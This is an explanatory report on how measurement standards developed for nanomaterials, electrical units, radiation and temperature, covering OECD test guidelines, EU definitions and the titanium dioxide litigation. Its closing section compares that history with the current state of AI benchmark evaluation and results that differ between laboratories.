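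The duties for cosmetics began to apply in 2013, before laboratories had agreed on how to measure the particles. In 2015, *Nanomaterials in consumer products* concluded that laboratories could determine average particle sizes with some reliability, but had no reliable methods for accurately measuring how many particles fell within each size range. The OECD, whose mostly wealthy member countries agree on test methods for chemicals, did not publish its guideline on particle size until 2022, more than twelve years after the EU adopted the cosmetics law.

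The law could still operate because it mainly required companies to disclose information, and a manufacturer that deliberately makes 30 nm titanium dioxide for sunscreen knows it is doing so. The lack of measurement methods was more of a problem for inspectors who wanted to dispute a company's declaration. The legislators expected their definition to need revision and included a procedure for this in the regulation.

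### Is the line arbitrary?

The European Commission's scientific advisers found no scientific evidence that 100 nm was the right upper limit and recorded it as a figure in common use. Effects that depend on size also occur above 100 nm, and the US Food and Drug Administration considers products with dimensions of up to 1,000 nm if those dimensions give them special properties. The 50 per cent threshold is no better supported. The Commission calls it a convention, by which a material is named after the majority of its particles.

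Trade associations complained that the threshold covered materials that people had long used safely. Non-governmental organisations objected to setting it at 50 per cent, because a smaller share of nanoparticles could also be harmful. France's health and safety agency, ANSES (2023), called the 2022 definition too restrictive and warned that it could weaken health and environmental protection.

The Commission replies that companies and inspectors need a yes-or-no answer. A definition based on "novel properties" would be hard to enforce, because those properties differ between materials and what counts as novel changes over time. A lower threshold would cover many more materials and, the Commission expects, create more borderline cases. The Commission also argues that the definition only identifies materials that may need closer examination, so a material outside it is not necessarily safe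 or unregulated.

The last argument is the important one, and it depends on what other rules exist. In food law, the European Food Safety Authority has guidance for conventional ingredients that contain a fraction of small particles, and it can require applicants to assess that fraction even if the ingredient is not legally a nanomaterial. In sectors without such a rule, a powder with 49 per cent small particles can be exempt from extra tests required for one with 51 per cent. The need for a threshold does not justify setting it at 50 per cent, and measurements cannot reliably distinguish those two powders.

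### Where harmonisation stands

When the Commission revised its definition in 2022, it expected each sector to update its own law by copying the new text or referring to it, as CosmeticOBS reported. The officials responsible for food and cosmetics had considered adopting the 2011 definition, but once the long review of it began, they decided to wait for the result.

In 2023, the biocides law and REACH still used the 2011 wording, so fullerenes remained on the list in REACH after the Commission's own definition had excluded them. Rauscher and colleagues advised companies to follow the laws as written until legislators changed them. In July 2025, Rasmussen and colleagues, some of whom work for the Commission, wrote that the EU still had several regulatory definitions.

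The cosmetics law is now changing, though mainly for other reasons. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a package to simplify chemicals legislation. In April 2026 the Parliament's environment committee took a cautious position on nanomaterials in cosmetics (National Law Review, *Chemicals Omnibus VI*, 2026). In June negotiators reached a provisional agreement that keeps the duty to notify nanomaterials but shortens the waiting period (Personal Care Insights, *EU reaches landmark Omnibus VI deal*). The Parliament and the member states' governments still had to endorse the agreement, and EU Transition Pathways (2026) expected formal adoption later in the year.

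## Reference particles and toxicity tests for nanomaterials

If a company doesn't know whether its nanomaterial powder is harmful, European law can require it to find out, using toxicity tests that regulators will accept. Many of these tests follow *test guidelines*, which are procedures that OECD member countries have agreed on.

### Why an OECD method has legal force

Under a 1981 OECD decision on the *mutual acceptance of data*, member countries must by law accept data from safety tests done properly in any other member country. According to the Malta Initiative (2025), a European network that promotes test methods for nanomaterials, the laboratory must use an agreed test guideline and follow the OECD's principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which govern how it plans, records and archives a study. Six countries outside the OECD have also joined.

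A Korean manufacturer can therefore test a powder once, in Seoul, and submit the same results in Berlin and Ottawa. Pohl, Morel and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Setting off on the right path* that avoiding repeat tests saves governments and industry about €309 million a year.

Countries must accept the data, but they can draw different conclusions from it. Japan, for example, regulates chemicals substance by substance, whatever their particle size, according to OECD (2025), a report to the organisation's governing council. The decision does not cover the OECD's guidance documents on testing.

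To develop a guideline for nanomaterials, an OECD working party first examines whether an existing method works on particles. If it doesn't, a member country can propose a new guideline or a change to an old one, but only through its national coordinator. Experts then write a procedure, and several laboratories try it on the same materials. This stage, called *validation*, has to show that the results are reproducible and relevant to the regulator's decision. Member countries comment on a draft, and the coordinators approve the final text by consensus.

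The resulting method is seldom the most advanced available. Pohl and colleagues advise scientists to write the minimum that lets a regulator decide instead of pursuing the best possible method. Laboratories around the world must be able to buy the equipment, preferably from competing suppliers.

### How particles upset a standard test

Most toxicity test guidelines were written for chemicals that dissolve. Unlike particles, a dissolved chemical spreads evenly through a liquid, so the amount a technician adds is a good estimate of the amount that reaches the cells or animals.

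Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a titanium dioxide powder kills lung cells. The cells lie at the bottom of a dish, under 3 millimetres of liquid, and the technician adds 10 micrograms of powder per millilitre. The particles tend to clump, and clumps sink faster. For a small sphere in water,

speed = (ρ − ρ_w) × g × d² / 18η,

where ρ is the density of the sphere, ρ_w the density of water, g the acceleration due to gravity, d the diameter and η the viscosity of water. Titanium dioxide has a density of about 4.2 grams per cubic centimetre, so a single particle 25 nm across sinks about a tenth of a millimetre in a day. A clump 1,000 nm across that is half water is less dense, but it sinks 3 millimetres in an hour because the speed depends on the square of the diameter.

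After an hour, nearly all the clumped powder would be lying on the cells, about 3 micrograms on each square centimetre. If the particles had stayed separate, only about a tenth of them would have reached the cells, mostly by random motion. Two laboratories could therefore add the same amount of powder but give their cells doses that differ tenfold. In a test on algae floating in water, clumping would reduce the dose, because the clumps would sink away from the algae.

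The dose that lands on a cell can also differ from the dose that enters it. Rasmussen and colleagues consider the internal dose the most relevant for understanding toxicity. Similarly, the ionization that radiologists measured in air differed from the energy that a patient's tissue absorbed.

The next step is to count the surviving cells. A common method uses a dye that changes colour in living cells, and an instrument measures how much light the liquid absorbs. Suppose untreated cells give a reading of 1.0 and the powder kills half of the treated ones. The reading should be 0.5. If particles left in the liquid absorb or scatter enough light to add 0.3, the reading will be 0.8, and the powder will seem to have killed only a fifth of the cells. Particles can also bind the dye and make a harmless powder look toxic. A laboratory can detect some of these errors by running the test with particles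 and no cells.

Particles can also interfere with a test less directly. Rasmussen and colleagues mention particles that deplete the nutrients in the liquid, which harms the cells even if the particles do not poison them. The growth medium in the standard algae test contains EDTA, a chemical that binds metals and can interfere with metal nanoparticles. OECD (2017), a status review of the guidelines, lists a proposal to leave out the EDTA.

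Even if all this goes well, the laboratory has to choose how to express the dose. Chemists normally use mass. Suppose 10 micrograms of a powder with 25 nm particles does as much harm as 100 micrograms of the same substance with 250 nm particles. By mass, the fine powder is ten times as toxic. It also has ten times the surface area per gram, so the two doses have equal surface areas and the powders are equally toxic by that measure. The fine dose contains a hundred times as many particles, so by particle number the fine powder is a hundredth as toxic. Rasmussen and colleagues report that scientists have not settled which measure is best.

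### From a committee discussion to new guidelines

The OECD's Chemicals Committee first discussed the safety of nanotechnologies in November 2004 (Carlander, 2018, *OECD Priorities and the Malta Project*). After two meetings in 2005, the OECD set up its Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials in 2006.

The working party finished reviewing the existing guidelines in 2009. According to the OECD, it found that many of them applied to nanomaterials, sometimes with conditions. Others were inadequate because laboratories could not yet reliably measure, dose, deliver or track the particles.

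Regulators predict whether a chemical will build up in living things from the ratio in which it divides between octanol, an oily liquid, and water. Insoluble particles don't divide between liquids in this way, and the 2017 status review classed all three guidelines for measuring this ratio as inapplicable. A substitute test, which measures how strongly particles repel water, became available in 2023.

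In 2007 the working party also planned a programme to test representative materials, which it completed in 2013. The programme covered 11 types of nanomaterial and about 59 properties and effects. The results gave the OECD a basis for deciding which guidelines to adapt.

On 19 September 2013 the OECD Council recommended that countries regulate nanomaterials under their existing chemicals laws, with adaptations, and use the test guidelines. The recommendation isn't binding, but it committed the OECD to adapting an existing system instead of building a separate one, so the gaps in the guidelines mattered more.

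The OECD's national coordinators approved the first new guideline for nanomaterials in April 2017, along with changes to two guidelines on inhalation. *Test No. 318* (2017) describes how to measure whether particles stay dispersed in water like that found in the environment. That year Germany asked the European Commission for money and political support to speed up the work. The resulting network is called the Malta Initiative because Malta held the presidency of the EU Council at the time. According to the Dutch public health institute, RIVM (2024), two EU-funded research projects, Gov4Nano and NanoHarmony, supported 13 of the OECD's projects.

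Guidelines on surface area and particle size followed in 2022. By the end of 2024, the OECD counted 15 completed projects on nanomaterials since 2017, but only six were new or adapted test guidelines. The other nine were guidance documents and reports, which mutual acceptance does not cover. Ten of the 15 governments and bodies that answered a 2024 OECD survey thought the work still did not cover some relevant areas.

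The OECD published two more guidelines on 2 July 2026 (National Law Review, *OECD Issues Two New Test Guidelines for Nanomaterials*, 2026). Test No. 127 measures dustiness, or how readily a powder releases airborne dust during handling. Dustiness matters because inhalation is the main risk for workers who handle dry powders. Test No. 322 measures how much of a nanomaterial dissolves in water and how fast.

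| Guideline | Property | Early step | Publication | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 318 | Staying dispersed in water | Experts agree on the need, January 2013 | October 2017 | 5 years |
| No. 125 | Particle size | Project starts, 2017 | 2022 | 5 years |
| No. 127 | Dustiness | Draft proposal exists by April 2018 | July 2026 | At least 8 years |
| No. 322 | Dissolving in water | Experts agree on the need, January 2013 | July 2026 | 13½ years |

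The same meeting in Berlin called for guidelines on both dispersion and dissolution. The dissolution guideline was still under development in 2020, according to *Developing a Guidance Document for the testing of dissolution and dispersion stability* (2020), a report from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt.

### Testing the test for dispersion

Germany formally proposed Test No. 318 in 2014. The University of Vienna then led a comparison with seven other laboratories in Germany, the United States, South Korea and India. OECD's *Report of the validation study supporting the development of the draft (new) TG 318* (2017) describes the comparison.

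The organisers sent the laboratories titanium dioxide, which clumps in some conditions, and silver particles, which should stay dispersed in all of them. Each laboratory was to break up clumps with ultrasound, put the particles in tubes of water and take samples over six hours. It then measured how much material was still suspended, as a percentage of the amount expected if nothing had settled or stuck to the tube. The laboratories varied the water's salt content, acidity and organic matter, and tried excluding carbon dioxide.

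Only one of the seven laboratories carried out every experiment, and only three completed the work on silver. Two laboratories got very different results for titanium dioxide, and the organisers learned that both had missed the draft's 24-hour limit for analysing samples. During the delay, particles had stuck to the walls of the tubes. Shaking the tubes overnight caused similar losses of silver, which one laboratory confirmed by comparing shaken and unshaken samples.

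The organisers excluded the most divergent results from their statistics. In the remaining data, the standard deviation between laboratories reached 29 per cent of the total concentration for titanium dioxide and 34 per cent for silver. The organisers considered this fully acceptable because losses during handling were about as large.

The laboratories agreed closely enough to distinguish a powder that stays suspended from one that sinks within hours, but not to tell whether 50 or 70 per cent of a powder remains suspended. The exclusions also make the agreement look better than an inspector could expect from laboratories new to the method. But the failures improved the guideline by showing that the 24-hour limit mattered and that technicians should shake samples by hand for only a few seconds. The organisers also reduced the number of measurements.

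### Measuring the size of known particles

The OECD's older guideline on particle size dates from 1981 and works only above 250 nm, so experts drafted a separate guideline, No. 125, for sizes from 1 to 1,000 nm. Thirty-one laboratories tested the draft in a comparison from May to September 2019, using up to nine methods. The organisers delivered their report in July 2021. Here are some results from OECD's *Validation Report on Particle and Fibre Size Distribution Measurements of Nanomaterials* (2022). The last column is twice the standard deviation between laboratories, and about 95 per cent of the laboratories' results should fall within that margin of the mean.

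| Material | Method | Mean diameter | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silica, nearly spherical | Atomic force microscope | 50.5 nm | ±8 nm (16%) |
| Silica, nearly spherical | Centrifuge | 44.7 nm | ±8.7 nm (19%) |
| Zinc oxide, irregular | Atomic force microscope | 154.9 nm | ±40 nm (26%) |
| Zinc oxide, irregular | Centrifuge | 190.5 nm | ±50.2 nm (26%) |
| Titanium dioxide, irregular | Centrifuge | 284 nm | ±86.6 nm (30%) |

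An atomic force microscope measures each particle's height by passing a fine tip over it. Its average counts every particle equally, while the centrifuge's gives more weight to large ones, so the two methods would differ somewhat even without errors. But laboratories using the same method also disagreed, especially on the irregular powders.

For zinc oxide, the median diameter under the atomic force microscope was 122 nm, with a margin of 34 nm. A laboratory could plausibly get anything from 88 to 156 nm, a range that includes the 100 nm limit in EU law. The estimate comes from only three laboratories, and electron microscopy is the preferred method for such cases in European guidance.

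The true spread is probably wider, because the organisers left sample preparation out of the comparison. They prepared the microscope samples themselves and gave the other laboratories written instructions, whereas a company's laboratory has to prepare its own samples from powder.

### Reference particles

A laboratory can check its instrument with a reference material. NIST supplies gold particles for this purpose in nominal sizes of 10, 30 and 60 nm, and states a separate diameter for each measuring method. For the smallest particles, the diameters range from 8.5 nm by atomic force microscopy to 13.5 nm by light scattering. They differ because the methods measure different things. Light scattering, for instance, includes the molecules and water that a particle drags along as it moves. NIST calls these figures reference values, a less demanding category than certified values.

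The European Commission's Joint Research Centre keeps a repository of nanomaterials, including the titanium dioxide and silver used in the dispersion study. The repository's materials are closer to commercial products than NIST's gold is. Laboratories use them mainly to test the same material, so that researchers can attribute any disagreement to the method or the laboratory rather than the sample.

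Particles that are easy to measure can make a method look better than it is. In the size comparison, atomic force microscopes measured a mixture of polystyrene spheres with a standard deviation of 1 per cent between laboratories, after the organisers excluded two of the five. For zinc oxide it was 13 per cent. A laboratory that gets the right answer for spheres has shown that its instrument works, but it may still measure an irregular, clumped powder badly. Rasmussen and colleagues list the availability of reference nanomaterials among the problems that still need more attention.

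### Why guidelines take so long

NanoHarmony used a survey and webinars to ask guideline developers, regulators and users what had held up their work. Pohl and colleagues, who took part in the project, report that research grants often end before the OECD process does and rarely cover the later rounds of comments. Comparisons between laboratories also take a long time to organise. Universities reward scientists for new papers and new funding, so a researcher on a short contract has little reason to spend years turning a finished method into a guideline. Small companies, contract laboratories and policymakers were underrepresented among the participants.

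Sample preparation is an example of the shortage of resources. The *Malta Initiative Priority List* (Heunisch, Bleeker and colleagues, March 2024) ranked 20 needs for the initiative. Preparing stable dispersions came first, because poor dispersions are a main cause of irreproducible results. The OECD was already revising its 2012 guidance on the subject, but slowly, for lack of resources.

The list gives each topic up to three points each for relevance to other tests, to regulation and to industry. It multiplies the total by a speed score, which ranges from 3 for work that should take three years or less to 1 for work that should take more than six. Only four of the 20 topics fell into the fastest category. Reproductive toxicity and dispersion both have 9 points for relevance, but dispersion has a final score of 27 and reproductive toxicity only 9, because the work on reproductive toxicity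 would take longer. This is a sensible way to get results from limited money, but it could keep postponing the hardest tests.

People who blame a lack of funding often depend on that funding, so their view deserves some caution, but the OECD agrees that the pace depends largely on the resources countries provide. When Gov4Nano and NanoHarmony ended in 2023, some of the 13 OECD projects they supported were unfinished, and RIVM was unsure how the work would continue. NanoHarmony called for long-term, dedicated funding in its white paper, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *NanoHarmony Publishes White Paper on OECD Test Guideline Development*.

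More money would not have solved every problem. In 2017 the OECD was planning a guideline on how well sewage treatment removes nanomaterials, but the project produced only a study report. Experts at a 2022 OECD webinar generally preferred computer models to experiments that were expensive, difficult and poorly reproducible, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

The materials are changing too. Heunisch and colleagues explain that researchers spent years developing ways to detect metal particles in living tissue, but that one of the main techniques is of little or no use for the carbon-based materials now becoming common. They estimate that full guidance on measuring these materials in tissue will take six years.

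### Titanium dioxide in court

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paints, medicines, food and toys. In 2016 the French agency ANSES proposed that the EU classify it as a carcinogen (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium dioxide*, 2025). The European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee supported classifying it as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled. In October 2019 the European Commission adopted a regulation requiring a warning on certain mixtures containing titanium dioxide powder, according to AIHA (2025), an American association for occupational health specialists.

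According to *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH* (General Court of the European Union, 2022), the classification applied to powders in which at least 1 per cent of particles were no more than 10 micrometres (10,000 nm) across. The rule was therefore not limited to nanomaterials, but the dispute centred on clumping, which also complicates tests on nanomaterials.

The decisive evidence was a study in which rats inhaled titanium dioxide and developed lung tumours. Lungs can clear some dust, but a large enough amount of insoluble dust overwhelms them. Tumours may then result from the overload rather than from the toxicity of the substance itself. The committee had to judge whether the overload in this study was acceptable, which depended on the volume of dust in the rats' lungs.

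Volume is mass divided by density. Suppose a rat's lungs contain 42 milligrams of titanium dioxide. At the density of the solid particles, 4.2 milligrams per cubic millimetre, the dust takes up

42 / 4.2 = 10 cubic millimetres.

If the particles form clumps that are half empty space, the clumps have a density of 2.1 and a volume of 20 cubic millimetres. The same mass could look acceptable when its volume is calculated from the density of the solid particles, and excessive when it is calculated from the density of the clumps.

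Manufacturers, importers and other companies challenged the classification, and the EU's General Court annulled it on 23 November 2022. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the court found the committee's conclusion about the overload implausible because the committee had not taken into account that the particles clump, and that clumps are less dense than the particles and fill more of the lungs. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) gives a second reason, which is that the classification is only for substances with an intrinsic property of causing cancer.

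France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta, in an independent opinion to the Court of Justice, recommended overturning the annulment, according to Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide the Court of Justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification*. The Court upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025. It found that the General Court had exceeded the limits of its review, but agreed that the committee had failed to consider everything relevant to assessing the study. The classification became invalid immediately, as the German testing company eco-INSTITUT (2025) explains.

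The companies won because the committee had overlooked a relevant factor in a study on which the classification depended. They did not have to prove that titanium dioxide is safe. A newer test guideline would not necessarily have prevented this oversight. The adapted inhalation guidelines include measuring how much of a poorly soluble material remains in the lungs, but someone must still choose a density to convert that mass into a volume.

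## How many years each field took, and whether the law waited

The European Union adopted its first binding rule on nanomaterials five years after the OECD began discussing their safety. Electrical units took 33 years to get their first binding rule, and radiation took about 60. The table dates all six milestones, with the years since the starting point in brackets.

| Milestone | Electrical units | Ionizing radiation | Manufactured nanomaterials |
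|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised need | 1861, British Association committee (0) | 1895, discovery of X-rays (0) | 2004, OECD discussion (0) |
| Agreed unit or definition | 1881, Paris congress (20) | 1928, roentgen (33) | 2011, EU definition (7) |
| Agreement between laboratories | 1911, shared volt (50) | 1931, X-ray standards (36) | Not yet for particles near 100 nm (22 so far) |
| Standing custodian | 1887, German national laboratory (26) | About 1924, the same laboratory (29) | 2009, European repository of test materials (5) |
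| First binding rule | 1894, American law (33) | 1955, East German X-ray rules (60) | 2009, EU cosmetics law (5) |
| Revision of the quantity | None, but new unit definitions in 1948 (87) | 1953, absorbed dose (58) | None |

Some of these dates are debatable. The count for radiation starts in 1895, before anyone could have complained about the lack of an X-ray unit. The German laboratory was already 37 years old when it took up X-ray standards, so the table gives the approximate date when that work began.

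The 2011 date for defining nanomaterials is the weakest because that definition is only European. Rasmussen and colleagues report that Chinese rules refer to the ISO definition, which sets no minimum share of small particles. In the United States, the environmental and drug agencies decided early on not to define the term.

### How the choice of dates changes the totals

Electricity took 20, 33, 50 or 87 years, depending on what counts as the finish. An international congress had defined the ohm after 20 years, and governments began putting units into law after 33. The main national laboratories were using the same volt after 50 years, and they replaced the definitions based on a mercury column and silver deposition with absolute units after 87.

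The fairest figure for household bills is 33 years, because the remaining differences between national volts were too small to affect them. Makers of precision wattmeters had to wait 50 years.

The starting date is just as flexible. Starting in 1851, when Weber published his absolute measurements of resistance, adds ten years to every total. Silsbee places the acute need to measure current and voltage in the 1880s, when companies were building power stations. Counting from 1881, the shared volt took 30 years.

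Radiation's total changes even more with the starting date. Laboratories reached agreement 36 years after the discovery of X-rays, but only six years after the London congress of 1925. Electricity's 50 years are also counted from a committee, so in one respect the six-year figure is the better comparison. But it leaves out the German and French work on units before 1925, so it makes radiation's progress look faster than it was.

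For nanomaterials, the first new test guideline took 13 years and the one on particle size took 18. Someone looking for a precedent for AI evaluation could find one for almost any figure from five to 87 years.

### Did the law wait?

Binding rules often came before laboratories agreed. Some rules required no measurement, some could work with a rough one, and others set a number that laboratories had to be able to check.

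| What the rule needed | Example | Had laboratories agreed? |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement | Danish licences for X-ray work, 1907 | No, the roentgen was 21 years away |
| No measurement | American orders on carbon nanotubes, 2022 | No, there were few acceptable toxicity studies |
| A rough measure | Electrical laws, 1894 | Yes for household bills, no for precision instruments |
| A rough measure | EU cosmetics law, 2009 | No, but manufacturers often knew what they had made |
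| A numerical limit | East German X-ray rules, 1955 | Yes, since 1931 |
| A numerical limit | American dose limits for nuclear licensees, 1957 | Yes for ordinary X-rays, which these limits did not cover |
| A numerical limit | EU rules on nanoforms under REACH, 2020 | Only for powders well away from the threshold |

The American orders show how a regulator can act with very little data. Carbon nanotubes are tiny hollow fibres that can improve the batteries of electric cars. Cutting electrode sheets coated with them can release dust that workers may inhale. Rasmussen and colleagues found only four long inhalation studies that met OECD standards, and these covered three kinds of nanotube. One kind, a thick, rigid nanotube called Mitsui-7, caused cancer in rodents.

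When a company applied to use new nanotubes in batteries, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used Mitsui-7 as a stand-in and estimated 2.0 to 6.8 extra cancers per million people, above its threshold of one per million. The agency therefore required that manufacturing release no nanotubes into workplace air and that the process be enclosed, which an inspector can check without knowing how toxic the nanotubes are.

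Rasmussen and colleagues think such decisions may be too cautious. The new nanotubes were probably unlike Mitsui-7, though the company kept their properties confidential. Almost all the EPA's nanotube decisions also forbid releases into American waters, because no nanotube has a full set of acceptable tests on fish, invertebrates and algae. The EPA regulated without the missing data, but its rules were stricter and more expensive for manufacturers as a result. A company can pay for its own inhalation study and ask for looser terms, but many consider the study too expensive.

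The electrical laws of 1894 needed measurements. Governments passed over the legal ohm of 1884 and waited ten years for a better value, but they did not wait in the same way for the volt.

Numerical limits are weaker evidence than they seem that law waits for measurement. East Germany's rule came 24 years after national laboratories agreed on how to measure X-rays, so a lack of agreement cannot explain the delay. Committees had been publishing advisory limits since 1934, and governments let employers decide whether to follow them.

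Under REACH, the EU set a numerical threshold for nanomaterials before laboratories could apply it reliably to every powder. But courts can overturn regulations made before the science is settled, as European judges did when they annulled the classification of titanium dioxide.

### What speeded the work and what slowed it

War is the best-documented cause of delay. In June 1939 the advisory committee on electrical units decided that British and American results agreed well enough to adopt absolute units on 1 January 1940. The German, Japanese and Soviet laboratories had not finished their measurements, but the committee thought waiting longer would make the change harder. The outbreak of war prevented its parent committee from meeting in September 1939 as planned, and the change came eight years late.

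The radiation commission did not meet between 1937 and 1950, and Taylor records that many of its original members died or were killed in that time. But the Second World War led to the atomic bomb project, where Herbert Parker developed his ideas for measuring dose from mixed radiation. Without the war, the commission would have met more often but might have had less reason to adopt the rad.

There is also good evidence that a shortage of money made comparisons between laboratories less frequent. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures gained authority over electrical standards in 1921, but its member countries had never given it much money, and British delegates opposed any major expansion of its laboratories. In 1928 a foundation, the International Education Board, gave 900,000 francs towards more space, and regular comparisons began in 1932. Within three years they had shown that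 the French ohm and volt did not match those of other countries.

X-ray laboratories had the same problem. Direct comparisons were rare because taking one country's standard to another's laboratory was slow and expensive, according to *Intercomparison of National Roentgen and Gamma Ray Exposure-Dose Standards*, by Wyckoff, Allisy and colleagues. Wyckoff's group instead sent a pair of small ionization chambers around four national laboratories, and the results matched earlier direct comparisons to within about 0.5 per cent.

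It is less clear that more money would have brought the milestones forward by many years. The 1910 comparison in Washington took seven weeks, and the trouble with silver deposits was chemical.

The evidence that commercial demand led countries to make electrical units compulsory is mostly timing. Telegraph companies used electrical measurements for decades without any country making a unit compulsory, whereas laws followed within about 15 years of the first power stations. But measurements of the ohm also improved greatly in the 1880s, and the dates alone are not enough to separate the two possible causes. Demand for nanomaterial safety data is weaker. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, companies may have no legal duty to produce the data and do not volunteer it, while researchers prefer new problems to routine tests.

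Unstable samples make it harder for laboratories to agree. American physicists found that humidity could change the resistance of some 1,000-ohm coils by 200 parts per million in three months. They solved this by sealing the coils in oil, and by the 1940s their best one-ohm coils typically changed by 0.2 parts per million between comparisons. Nanomaterials are harder to standardise because two batches with the same chemical formula can differ in particle size or surface and have different effects.

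The number of methods needed, rather than instability, may be the main reason nanomaterials are taking so long. The guidelines on dispersion and particle size each took about five years, close to the six years between the London congress and agreement on X-rays. But nanomaterials need dozens of such methods, whereas the X-ray committee began with one unit. Comparing the times makes progress on nanomaterials look somewhat better than it is, because the X-ray laboratories' results agreed to within about 1 per cent, while results for irregular particles still differ by far more.

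The idea that large committees caused delay is mostly a guess, despite Taylor's complaints. The large committee adopted the roentgen three years after the London congress, and the reformed commission of 13 also took three years to adopt the rad. American and British committees had already circulated proposals for measuring energy before the 1950 meeting, which would have helped a committee of any size. A wide membership can also be useful. Pohl and colleagues recommend involving experts from different countries early, because they can warn that a test needs equipment their laboratories cannot easily get.

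### Temperature as a further case

Temperature took much longer than any of the three fields. In the 1590s Galileo was experimenting with the thermoscope, a tube in which water moved as the air above it warmed or cooled. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker kept his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book about the subject, quotes him.

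*Evolution of temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024) describes a thermometer from 1754 marked with 18 scales. Makers had calibrated thermometers using the melting point of butter and the temperature of a deep cellar under the Paris Observatory. By the early 1800s most thermometers used one or more of three scales, although scientists had made no concerted effort to reduce the number. William Thomson and James Joule gave temperature a firm basis in physics in the 1850s, and the first international scale followed in 1927.

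The 1927 temperature scale came 234 years after Halley's complaint and about 75 years after the work of Thomson and Joule, so the choice of starting date matters here as well. Like the mercury column, the scale was a practical substitute. Measuring temperature from basic physics is so slow that even a modern gas thermometer can take a week to produce one reading, so the scale relied on more convenient instruments, such as platinum resistance thermometers.

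Machin's history of temperature measurement does not cover legislation, so we cannot use it to tell whether the law waited. Drinking water is a closer comparison for regulators. Burtell and Toner (2024), in *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, write that it took decades to identify contaminants, assess their effects and build devices to detect them. The EPA now has a detection method and an acceptable concentration for each contaminant on its list, but Burtell and Toner do not give dates for these steps or say which limits came before reliable tests.

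### Three hand-picked cases

Measurement succeeded in electricity and radiation, and people who worked on it wrote much of the history. The comparison leaves out fields where laboratories tried to agree on measurements and gave up. Including them would make the typical wait longer, and some would have no end date. Nanomaterials correct this bias only slightly, because their outcome is still open.

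The cases are not independent either. The national laboratories that radiation researchers relied on came out of the campaigns for electrical standards, and Taylor adapted his portable X-ray chamber from an instrument in the American bureau's electrical division. Nanomaterials testing built on the OECD's existing system for testing chemicals. A field without such institutions might take longer than radiation did, even with better instruments.

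Science now has more people and faster communication, but agreeing on how to measure something can still take years. Electrical comparisons once depended on scientists who happened to be crossing the Atlantic, and laboratories can now share data the same day. The project behind the guideline on particle size still lasted roughly five years, of which the laboratories' measurements took about five months. The rest included preparing samples, analysing disagreements and getting governments to approve a text, and faster communication does little to shorten that work.

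The sorting of rules is biased because laws that governments decided not to write are hard to find. The delay over the legal ohm is known only because a conference had already adopted the unit. Other governments may have considered a limit, found that laboratories could not check it, and dropped the idea without leaving much of a record. The three histories show that binding rules can come before settled measurements, but not how often governments chose to wait.

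## Where AI evaluation stands on the same milestones

AI evaluation has clearly reached only the first of the six milestones. This was its position in December 2026:

| Milestone | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Recognised need | Reached by 2019 |
| Agreed unit or definition | Not reached |
| Agreement between laboratories | To within 1.6 percentage points on one easy test, in 2024 |
| Standing custodian | National institutes and an international network exist, but have no common standard to look after |
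| First binding rule | Laws require disclosure, audits and safeguards, but no particular score |
| Revision of the quantity | Testers often replace a test, without having agreed on what it should measure |

As in the other fields, the starting date is debatable. *SafetyRepro* (2026), a paper on unstable results in safety tests, cites research from 2019 showing that published benchmark results understated how much scores vary from run to run. Governments took up the problem together in November 2024 by setting up an international network of AI safety institutes. Counting from 2019, the field is seven years old, which is how long after Röntgen's discovery of X-rays doctors were starting to judge doses by the colour of Holzknecht's salts.

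### What the scores measure

A benchmark score usually has a clear arithmetic meaning, such as the percentage of questions a system answered correctly, but it is much less clear what ability the score represents. Keller and colleagues, at NIST's AI centre, write that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what was measured. They also raise open questions, some of which a metrologist would want to answer before publishing a test method: how much the result depends on the wording of the prompt, how a tester can find out whether the system saw the questions during training, and when one AI system can reliably grade another. They also ask how well tests before release predict a system's behaviour afterwards, which is the most important question for a regulator deciding whether to allow the release.

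*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed how researchers design benchmarks for language models. Twenty-nine specialists read 445 articles that introduced a benchmark, selected from 46,114 conference articles from 2018 to 2024. About 78 per cent of the 445 articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has many reasonable definitions. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

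Even a well-defined ability can be hard to sample fairly. Bean and colleagues point out that a maths exam designed to be taken without a calculator uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam does not predict how the model will handle larger numbers.

The review's percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Benchmarks published since 2024 may be better than the ones it covered.

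Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI evaluation "a sort of wild-west of largely incommensurable practices". He proposes a formal theory that would define what testers can observe about an AI system and when a number can represent it. One condition is that if system A is at least as capable as B, and B is at least as capable as C, then A must be at least as capable as C.

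AI systems can easily break this condition. Suppose three systems take three tests:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Biology | B | C | A |
| Law | C | A | B |

If AI system A beats system B on two tests out of three, B beats system C on two, and C beats A on two, then "better on most tests" cannot rank the systems, and no single number can represent that relation. A tester could average the scores instead, but somebody would have to decide how much each test counts, as the ICRP does for the organs of the body. Perrier's paper outlines a research programme and does not propose any units.

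### One model, three institutes

In October and November 2024, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B. They could all test the same model because anyone can download it. Electrical laboratories had similarly sent one another coils to measure. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results of the model tests.

One test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. Singapore still got 89.9 per cent, while the United States got 96.4 per cent.

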